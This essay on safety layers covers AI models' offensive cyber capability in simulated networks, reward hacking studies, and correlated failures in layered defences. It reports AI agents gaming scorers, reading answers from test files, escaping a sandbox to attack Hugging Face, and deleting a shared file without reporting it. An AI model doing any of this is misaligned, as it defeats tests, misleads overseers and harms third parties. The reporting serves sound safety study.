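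AI did not cause most of this fall, which came before language models could write serious exploits, but it has since made flaws cheaper to find. Xint, a company that sells AI security testing, asked several generally available models to find one critical flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. According to Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*, the flaw was out of reach in May 2026, but a model found it for $43 in July and another for about $4 in September. The test covered a single flaw and Xint has an interest in the result, but a tenfold fall in two months would still be large if the result were considerably exaggerated.

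Defenders can't speed up as easily, since a bad patch can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Organisations therefore test patches before installing them, and testing takes days. In December 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still advised organisations to patch within hours and to expose fewer systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Exposing fewer systems is easier, because owners have more time to test patches for systems that outsiders can't reach.

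### The trusted internal network

For decades, organisations put a firewall between their network and the internet and largely trusted everything inside the network. An employee in the office could often reach a file server or payroll system with few further checks. This was reasonable when a company had a few dozen computers in one building, because an intruder had few ways in.

As organisations grew and connected laptops, contractors and cloud services, attackers gained many more ways into their networks. If each device independently has a 0.1% chance of being the source of a break-in each year, a network of 50 devices has a 5% chance of at least one break-in a year, and a network of 5,000 has a chance of over 99%. In 2013 thieves stole login details from a refrigeration contractor of the American retailer Target, used them to reach the payment terminals and took about 40 million card numbers.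 The network that the layer protected had grown more than the attackers' skill had.

Google began to drop the idea of a trusted internal network after intruders got into its systems in 2009. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the standard description of the approach that replaced it, *zero trust*, in Special Publication 800-207 in 2020. Under this design, being on the internal network doesn't give anyone access. When someone requests a file, a program called the policy engine checks who is asking, the state of their device and the rules for that file. If it approves the request, an enforcement point opens a connection to that file alone for that session. A request for another file requires the same checks.

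An intruder with a stolen laptop might be able to reach 500 servers on the old kind of network, but only the handful that the laptop's owner uses on a zero trust network. The intruder can still try to take over other people's accounts one at a time, so part of the improvement is friction. A check on a cryptographic key in the device is closer to a barrier, since no amount of work inside the network produces the key. NIST also warns that zero trust has weak points, including stolen login details and the policy engine. Login details are still a common weakness. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that AI models from four developers reached real-world systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, and that most of them got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

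### Anthropic's warning about friction

Anthropic, an AI developer, announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In its technical account of the model, Anthropic warned that defences that rely mainly on friction could become much weaker against attackers who use AI models. Such defences make an attack tedious but not impossible, and an attacker can run many copies of a model at once to do the tedious work. Anthropic continued to recommend defences that impose hard barriers.

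*What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* (Borah, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos produced 181 working exploits from a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with two for Anthropic's previous flagship model. The skilled work needed to turn a known flaw into a working exploit had protected many systems. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's ability to develop exploits as one of the main reasons Anthropic did not release it generally. Anthropic instead offered it through a restricted programme, Project Glasswing.

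### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures how well AI models can attack computer networks. It builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours.

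AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the range. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The range had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended network. The model also had no clear cost advantage yet. Bowley (2026, *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*) calculated from AISI's data that a human expert would have done the job more cheaply and reliably.

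AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a much harder range called Zero Energy. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planned route for attackers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models got through in every completed run. The figures below combine AISI's two tests with details from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

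| Model | Range | Reported in 2026 | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | April | 3 of 10 | not given | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | December | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | December | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | December | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

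The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median cost was $168, so an expert who charges $100 an hour would have to break into the network in under two hours to be cheaper. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but a model that failed one time in five would still have about a 7% chance of doing so.

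The test conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to make the public versions refuse such work. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI model was watching for intruders and responding to them. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest patches. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over any of the outer machines, so the result does not show how they would have done from the starting point AISI had planned.

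The test may understate what attackers could do. AISI notes that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services, so it lacked both the clutter that makes real networks easier to attack and some of the tools that protect them.

The lack of defenders matters most for friction, because friction also gives defenders time to respond. The security writer Winn Schwartau put this as a formula in the 1990s, in which a layer protects a system if it delays an attacker for longer than defenders need to detect the attack and react. A median run of 15.4 hours leaves an alert team plenty of time. But a firm whose security staff leave at six in the evening and return at nine the next morning has nobody watching for 15 hours, almost three times as long as the fastest run.

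Tests by Irregular, a company that assesses AI models for security risks, gave more mixed results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on tasks involving real software and hardware, the model had success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, up from between 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, so some targets are still out of reach, but capability is growing quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of security task leading models could complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold increase per year. AISI's previous estimate was a doubling every eight months.

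### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same models, and they have an advantage in finding flaws. A software company can search its own product before release and fix what it finds for every customer at once. If a model can find a serious flaw for $4, the company can afford thousands of searches. An attacker who later uses the same model will mostly find flaws the company has already fixed.

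The advantage lasts only while the company has a model at least as good as the attacker's. Project Glasswing gives selected defenders a head start, but other developers catch up, and some publish models that anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. In AISI's 2025 evaluations, these open models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in security skills, and the institute has since measured smaller gaps. It warns that these gaps do not predict how soon open models will match the most recent jumps in capability.

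Companies are already fixing flaws at a record rate. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in a single month, according to a speech by the head of the NCSC reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). But each fix helps only the users who install it. As flaws become easier to find, much of the problem moves from the companies that write software to the hospitals, councils and small firms that have to patch it, and their 55-day patching routines have not sped up to match.

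Up to early November 2026, officials had not seen attacks rise in line with the number of flaws found. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, suggests that criminals have no need to look for new flaws because ones that are years old still earn them enough money. On this view, the difficulty of finding flaws was not holding most attackers back, so reducing it changes little at first.

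Later that month, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used only familiar weaknesses and tools, but worked faster, at lower cost and on a larger scale. The sum at the start of the section would predict this, because when *c* falls, attackers can make money from targets they used to ignore without needing better methods. The NCSC still regards established security practice as sound, and says that AI leaves less margin for organisations that neglect it. However, the NCSC describes the rise without giving a count, and organisations may also have become better at noticing when attackers use AI.

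Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, has argued that defenders can't automate their work as freely as attackers can. An attacker's program can immediately check whether an attack worked, and the attacker loses little if it failed. A defender's program acts on systems that people are using, often without a clear sign of success, and a wrong firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect. So a person has to weigh each action, which takes time that an attacker doesn't need. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, likewise identifies attackers' greater freedom to automate as the central risk.

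The disadvantage is smaller for some defensive actions than for others. Chismon's post suggests judging them by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Cutting one suspicious laptop off from the network for an hour affects one person and is easy to undo, so a firm could reasonably let an AI agent do it at three in the morning. But a hospital would probably want to wake someone up before changing the firewall in front of its patient records.

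## Proxy measures under strong optimisation

Security layers come under pressure from people who want to get past them. Other safety layers come under similar pressure from the system they guard, because developers train or instruct that system to do well on them. For example, a company might accept an AI agent's code only if it passes a set of automatic tests, or a developer might give a model a low reward in training whenever it produces something dangerous.

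The tests are strictly a safety layer, since their only purpose is to keep faulty code out. A reward is a safety layer in a looser sense, like the cooling jacket, because it also steers the system towards its task. Both the tests and the reward are *proxies*, measurable stand-ins for what people want.

### How a score stops tracking the goal

Suppose a shop wants a program that calculates delivery charges, and checks it against 20 past orders. If whoever writes the program can't see those orders, a program that gets all 20 right almost certainly does the calculation correctly. An agent that can open the test file can instead write a program that looks up the 20 answers and charges nothing for any other order. That program also scores 20 out of 20. The test was reliable as long as the system could find no way to pass except by writing correct code. This assumption was unstated, like the ones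 behind Ariane 5.

An *optimiser* is any process that searches for high-scoring options, and it is stronger if it considers more options or searches more cleverly. A weak optimiser mostly finds the common ways of scoring well, which are usually good ones. A strong optimiser also finds rare options that score well but serve the goal poorly, and it keeps them if they score highest. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

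An outside attacker chooses a target, supplies the resources for the attack, and gives up if it takes too many. In training, the developer supplies the resources for the search and wants it to be thorough, because the same search that finds ways to exploit the proxy also finds good solutions. Safeguards that make exploiting the proxy harder but not impossible therefore give little protection. But unlike a defender facing an outside attacker, the developer controls the search, and can stop it early or correct the score partway through.

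### Nine proxies in four simulations

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, were the first to study systematically how reward hacking changes with capability. They built nine flawed rewards for four simulations, which covered road traffic, a COVID epidemic, the Atari game Riverraid and insulin treatment for diabetes. They trained neural networks on each flawed reward and scored the networks by the true reward, the goal they chose for that simulation.

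Their main measure of capability was the size of the network, which they increased between a hundredfold and ten-thousandfold. The true reward fell in five cases, and in four of them it fell suddenly:

| Simulation | Flaw in the reward | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Sudden fall |
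| Traffic | Measures average speed instead of commute time | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Sudden fall |
| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | No fall |
| COVID | Leaves out political cost | Sudden fall |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No fall |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No fall |
| Diabetes | Measures health risk instead of cost | Fall, but not sudden |

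(Researchers dispute how far such jumps depend on the choice of measure.)

Larger networks are not always more capable, so Pan and colleagues varied capability in three other ways. In Riverraid, they trained for longer. With the reward that undervalued smooth movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell, even though making the network larger had done no harm. In the traffic simulation, they let the program control acceleration more finely, and in the COVID simulation, they gave it better information by testing more of the population. In both simulations, the true reward fell, though only slightly in the COVID case, while the proxy reward stayed about the same, so monitoring the proxy alone would not have revealed the decline.

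### The cars that never merged

The clearest example is a highway with a slip road, where a neural network controls some of the cars and a standard model of human driving controls the others. The reward measures average speed, a seemingly close proxy for short commutes, which are part of the true goal. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and left them there.

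Keeping a car from merging can score well on average speed even though it increases the average travel time, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20 cars are driving along a 3-kilometre stretch and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 travel at 27 metres per second and each trip takes 111 seconds. If it stays put, the other 20 travel at 30 metres per second and finish in 100 seconds. The average speed, counting the stopped car as zero, rises from 27 to 600/21 = 28.6 metres per second. But after ten minutes the average travel time is (20 × 100 + 600)/21 = 124 seconds and still rising, because one driver has not moved.

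At these speeds, stopping a car raises the average speed only if more than nine others are moving, so the same reward would have been safe on a quieter road. On the busy road the reward was flawed from the start, but only the larger networks exploited the flaw.

Measuring how closely a proxy tracks the goal gives some warning of this. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of each network. The correlation was negative in the example with the stopped cars, where reward hacking was worst, and the most closely correlated pairs showed no reward hacking. But the true reward also fell in cases where the correlation was clearly positive, both early in training and at the end. The correlation is measured on behaviour that a system already shows, and a stronger optimiser may move to behaviour that was absent from the sample.

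### Proxies that did no harm

Four of the nine proxies caused no fall as the networks grew. In one version of Riverraid, the reward encouraged the plane to survive while shooting as little as possible, although the true goal was a high game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints. The skill that raised the proxy also served the goal. (Some networks did find a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without flying.)

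Two of the five falls also depend on the choice of true goal. In the diabetes simulation, the larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, which many patients would call a success. Pan and colleagues counted it as a failure because their goal was that of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment. At the prices they used, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, and the larger networks' extra insulin still cost more than it saved. In the COVID simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but it scored badly because early restrictions are politically unpopular. The stopped cars are better evidence because hardly anyone would want that result.

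Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad behaviour without using the true reward, by comparing each network's actions with those of a small network that people had checked. They measured how often a detector rated an unacceptable network as more unusual than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. One detector scored 89% on the traffic bottleneck task and 45% on the COVID task. Every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task, and each task included only 10 to 23 networks.

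### The peak in a reward model's usefulness

The rewards in these simulations were formulas written by hand. For language models, developers often use a *reward model*, a network trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far one can optimise against such a model before the answers get worse.

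Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of people, because collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then selected or trained for answers that a small model scored highly, and checked those answers with the large model, whose score they called the *gold* score.

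The simplest method is *best-of-n* sampling, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks one. A larger *n* means stronger optimisation. To compare methods, Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimised answers had moved from the original model's. The *KL divergence* takes each answer the optimised system gives, asks how many times more likely that answer has become, and averages the logarithm of that ratio. For best-of-n it is

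KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

They defined the distance *d* as the square root of the KL divergence and *R* as the gain in gold score over the original model. Two curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here α sets how much the answers gain per unit of distance, and β sets how fast the gain wears off. Both depend on the reward model and the method. (The second curve is unreliable very close to *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite.)

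For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2β*d*. The peak is where the slope is zero, at *d* = α/2β, and putting that value back into the formula gives a height of α²/4β. At twice the peak distance the whole gain is gone, and beyond that the answers are worse than with no optimisation. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve gives:

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Distance (*d*) | Gain in gold score (*R*) |
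|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.0 | 0 |

The small reward model's own score keeps rising throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. In this case, researchers used data from weaker optimisation to forecast how a proxy would become less reliable under stronger optimisation.

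Larger reward models have a lower β, which makes the peak higher and puts it at a larger *d*. If β in the example fell by half, the best number of answers would rise from 147 to 24 million, and the peak gain would double. The improvement is slow, though, because β changes roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. In reinforcement learning, the peak is at *d* = *e* to the power (α/β − 1). Because α hardly depends on the reward model's size in this case, the lower β of a larger model again moves the peak to a larger *d*.

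The averages are much smoother than the results for single questions. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", one small reward model picked "A sponge" from 10 answers, a tornado from 100 and a pothole from 30,000. The score it gave its pick rose each time. The gold score fell from 0.48 for the sponge to −0.34 for the tornado, then rose to 0.55 for the pothole. Most people would prefer the sponge to the pothole, so the gold model is a proxy too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between the gold labels and what people want.

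"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also provides some evidence that a bigger model does not necessarily need a better reward. When a model with 6 billion parameters wrote the answers instead of one with 1.2 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. The larger model started from better answers and gained less, but it did not exploit the reward model more. The experiment tested only two sizes, but in it, exploitation of the reward model depended on the amount of optimisation rather than the size of the model being optimised.

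A developer can also retrain the reward model as the answers change. If the developer does this *k* times at equal intervals, and α and β stay constant, the formula for reinforcement learning gains an extra term, β*d* ln *k*, which moves the peak to *k* times its original value of *d*. Retraining works only while people can still judge the new answers, and Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail if the intervals became too short.

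### How much optimisation the data can support

A similar curve appears in newer methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when another language model judges quality. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as answer length, so weaker systems can be more prone to some kinds of over-optimisation.

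Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In a simplified model, where the true quality of answers follows a bell curve, they prove that

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

where σ is the spread in quality, *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows, *M* is the number of comparisons in the data and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If *p* is 1% and *M* is 100,000, the data term is 7.6, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 5,400 answers. More optimisation can't raise the limit, and it may make the answers worse. A hundred times as much data would raise the limit by only 27%.

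Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak depends on *M* with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. The predicted square root of the logarithm fitted well, although for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. On either curve, a developer who keeps optimising harder needs enormously more data to keep the proxy reliable. The calculation resembles the one for a relief valve, because the developer can use it before training starts to work out how much optimisation the proxy can take. Nobody has yet tested it with human preferences.

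### Agents that exploit their tests

Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for models that could deliberately manipulate the reward, which theirs could not. Three years later, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, described models that exploited bugs in scoring code instead of solving the problem. METR found that the same models disavowed such methods when asked about them, so the failure did not come from misunderstanding what users wanted. The traffic networks, by contrast, had no information about commuters' wishes beyond the reward.

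The gap between passing a test and doing the task can be large. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 22 models on 23 security tasks in which a model proves that it broke into a system by finding a hidden string of text. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so using the pass rate as a measure of skill would overestimate their skill by more than half. Some models looked up published solutions, and some read the answer from the test's own files.

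Telling models not to cheat has mixed results. In one of METR's tests, which MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces, a model cheated in 80% of attempts both with and without the instruction "Please do not cheat". Asking it to use only methods the designer had probably intended raised the rate to 95%. In Kouremetis's tests, strict instructions cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under some instructions, and much of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure.

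The consequences also grow as agents become more skilled. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a security benchmark broke out of their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. A weaker agent with the same aim would probably have failed to escape the sandbox.

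### Lower rates in newer models

If capability alone determined how often models exploit proxies, the strongest models should now cheat most. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, points the other way. Its test has 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. In one, according to Faisal, an agent had to free space in a shared store of files and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent then finished without reporting it. The rates below come from Gray Swan and Faisal:

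| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | various | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

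GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every run, cheated least. The uncertainty is considerable (Claude Opus 5.5's range is 1.2% to 7.8%) but too small to explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The claim that more capable models exploit proxies more is therefore false of current models, though it may still be true when everything else stays the same. Pan and colleagues changed one feature of a network at a time and kept the reward fixed, whereas Gray Swan compared finished products from companies that train their models differently. The networks in the traffic simulation learned only from the flawed reward. Language models also receive other training, and their developers can penalise cheating directly.

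Comparisons between models from the same company fit this explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheated less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The difference was smaller in AISI's security tests, where GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs (The Decoder, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*, 2026). But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found more unsanctioned activity from GPT-6 Astra than from earlier OpenAI models.

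A model's ability to find exploits is different from its tendency to use them. More capable models are better at finding exploits, but training can make a model less likely to use the ones it finds. If training has this effect, much of the protection now comes from the training instead of the score, and the training is not an independent layer.

A cheating rate is also a proxy. Evaluators usually rely on people or language models to spot cheating, and Efroni (2026) notes that both can be unreliable. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, the paper in which Efroni makes this point, plants exploits that a program can detect automatically. This gives a reliable count of the planted exploits, but it would miss any others that a stronger model might find. NIST has also warned that cheating may become a bigger problem for evaluators if more capable models get better at finding new methods. Gray Swan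 keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes it harder for developers to train for the test.

The tendency to cheat also depends on the setting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. A low rate of cheating by single agents is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave in a team.

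Even a stable, low rate of cheating would be hard to detect with spot checks. If an agent did 10,000 tasks a day and cheated as often as GPT-6.2 Astra did in Gray Swan's scenarios, it would cheat about 80 times a day. A reviewer who checked 50 tasks at random would have a 67% chance of finding no cheating. At Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate, the same reviewer would expect to find about 31 cheats and would know at once not to trust the test scores.

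## Why stacked layers can fail together

If faulty code is getting past a company's automatic tests, the company can add an AI model to review each change, and then an engineer to read a sample of the changes. Each layer will miss some faults, but a fault does harm only if it gets past all of them. Engineers call this approach *defence in depth*.

Nuclear plants have relied on layered safeguards for decades. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, describes them as overlapping provisions, so that if one fails, others can compensate. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the example of infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing are each imperfect but together greatly reduce the risk. AI developers now combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, according to a November 2025 update of the report.

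The case for defence in depth is that several unreliable safety layers can together be safer than one reliable layer. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one safety method that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If any one of the ten is enough to prevent harm and they fail independently, all ten fail together once in 10 billion times. Developers then don't need a near-perfect layer, which nobody knows how to build for AI models.

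### What a shared cause does to the sum

If three layers each miss 10% of dangerous events and fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of those events get through all three. If a tenth of each layer's misses instead come from a single cause that disables all three, such as a power cut, that cause alone lets through 1% of events. Each layer misses another 9% for independent reasons, and all three miss the same event this way about 0.07% of the time. In total, about 1.1% of events get through, roughly eleven times as many as when all failures are independent.

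Reliability engineers call the shared portion of the misses the *beta factor*, β. If *n* layers each miss a share *p* of events, the share that gets through is about

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ

Adding layers shrinks only the second term. For layers that each miss 10%, the formula gives:

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Three layers | Ten layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.00000001% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
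| 10% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

When β is 10%, seven more layers achieve almost nothing, while halving β would cut the total for three layers to 0.6%.

A common cause may be a shared design, as with Ariane 5's identical computers, or something outside the layers. Nuclear designers require safety systems to keep working after any single part fails. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami flooded most of the backup generators at once. NEI Magazine notes that the plant's equipment had coped remarkably well with conditions beyond its design, but that a rule about single failures was inadequate against a cause that affected so much of it. Layers can also depend on the same response. Gregoire points out in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* that the barriers around a nuclear site are not independent, because they only detect or delay intruders. If the guards don't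 come, a second fence only delays the intruders longer.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Layers can fail together even if they share no parts. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs for the same task, and a computer picks the majority answer. The method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

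Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They had instructions not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

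The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not after a computer has rounded the numbers. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. One explanation for shared mistakes is that some cases are harder for everybody. Suppose three layers each miss 55% of the hardest tenth of cases and 5% of the rest, for an average of 10%. Even if their failures are otherwise independent, together they let through 1.7% of all cases, compared with 0.1% if every case were equally hard. An attacker who can recognise the hard cases and tries only those gets through 17% of the time.

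The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, and supporters of N-version programming criticised it. Knight and Leveson concluded only that extra versions may help less than the theory predicts. A later analysis by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) suggested that minor changes in working conditions would do little to prevent shared faults. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that independence is also hard to prove by testing when a system must almost never fail. Three independent layers that each fail once in a thousand trials should fail together once in a billion, so a tester would need billions of trials to check.

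Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Their 48 programs, written in three programming languages, produced 429 joint failures, while 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs used the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Majority voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million cases. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that accounted for more than half of all failures. At the 95th percentile, a single program failed 429 times and a group of three failed 419 times, so voting did little to correct mistakes that many programs shared.

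A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), covered twelve models and 224 problems. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a vote among five of its programs gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

### How growing capability becomes a common cause

A bank might identify customers by their voice on the telephone, a scanned signature and a video call. All three checks work because convincing imitation is difficult. If a program can imitate people well in every medium, all three checks may fail at about the same time.

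Stacked layers can fail together if they all depend on attackers lacking the same ability. This is probably common, because people choose layers that work against current threats, and it is easy to build those layers around whatever attackers can't yet do. The bank can check for this by asking what a fraudster would need to be able to do to get past each layer. If the answer is "imitate the customer" for all three, they offer much less protection than they seem to.

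For the layers to fail together, a gain in capability must also remove the weakness everywhere, which is a less certain assumption. Imitating a voice and imitating a moving face are different skills, and a program could have one years before the other. The assumption is more plausible for a general-purpose system that improves at many tasks at once.

Finally, the layers fail together only if they stop working at similar levels of capability, or if the bank doesn't notice when the first one stops working. If voice recognition stops working well before the video call does, the bank has time to replace it. But a fraudster who fools the voice check and then fails the video call causes no loss, so nobody may investigate how far he got. The bank would have a warning if it recorded which layers each attempt got past and which one stopped it.

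If all this holds, the layers' past record is a poor guide to how they will perform together. Suppose each of the three layers misses 1% of weak imitations and 90% of strong ones, and the layers fail independently within each kind. While all imitations are weak, one in a million gets through all three. Once a tenth of them are strong, each layer misses 9.9% on average. Multiplying the three averages gives a prediction of 0.1%, but 7.3% actually get through (0.1 × 0.9³). Earlier tests would have found no correlation between the layers' failures, because the strong imitations that make them fail together did not yet exist.

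### Layers of different kinds

One could object that the bank chose its layers badly. It could require a physical card, limit the size of transfers and hold large payments for a day. Someone who imitated the customer's voice perfectly would still lack the card and be bound by the limit. Physical, procedural and computational layers generally have different weaknesses, so a single new skill is unlikely to defeat them all.

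Tests of AI agents provide some evidence for this. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested layers that check an agent's proposed actions, using 560 actions that they should have blocked. Fixed rules missed 13.4% of these, and a language model acting as a judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% together missed 5.2%, when independent misses would have given 1.1%. By the beta-factor formula, a little under half of each judge's misses would have a common cause.

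Yang did not establish that the rules and the judges are independent, because they missed too few of the same actions to tell. No one tried to evade them, either. Someone who knows the rules could write an action that matches none of them, and would then only need to fool the judge. A layer that is different may also be weak. The rules missed 52.9% of a set of mostly cloud-computing actions that they were not written for.

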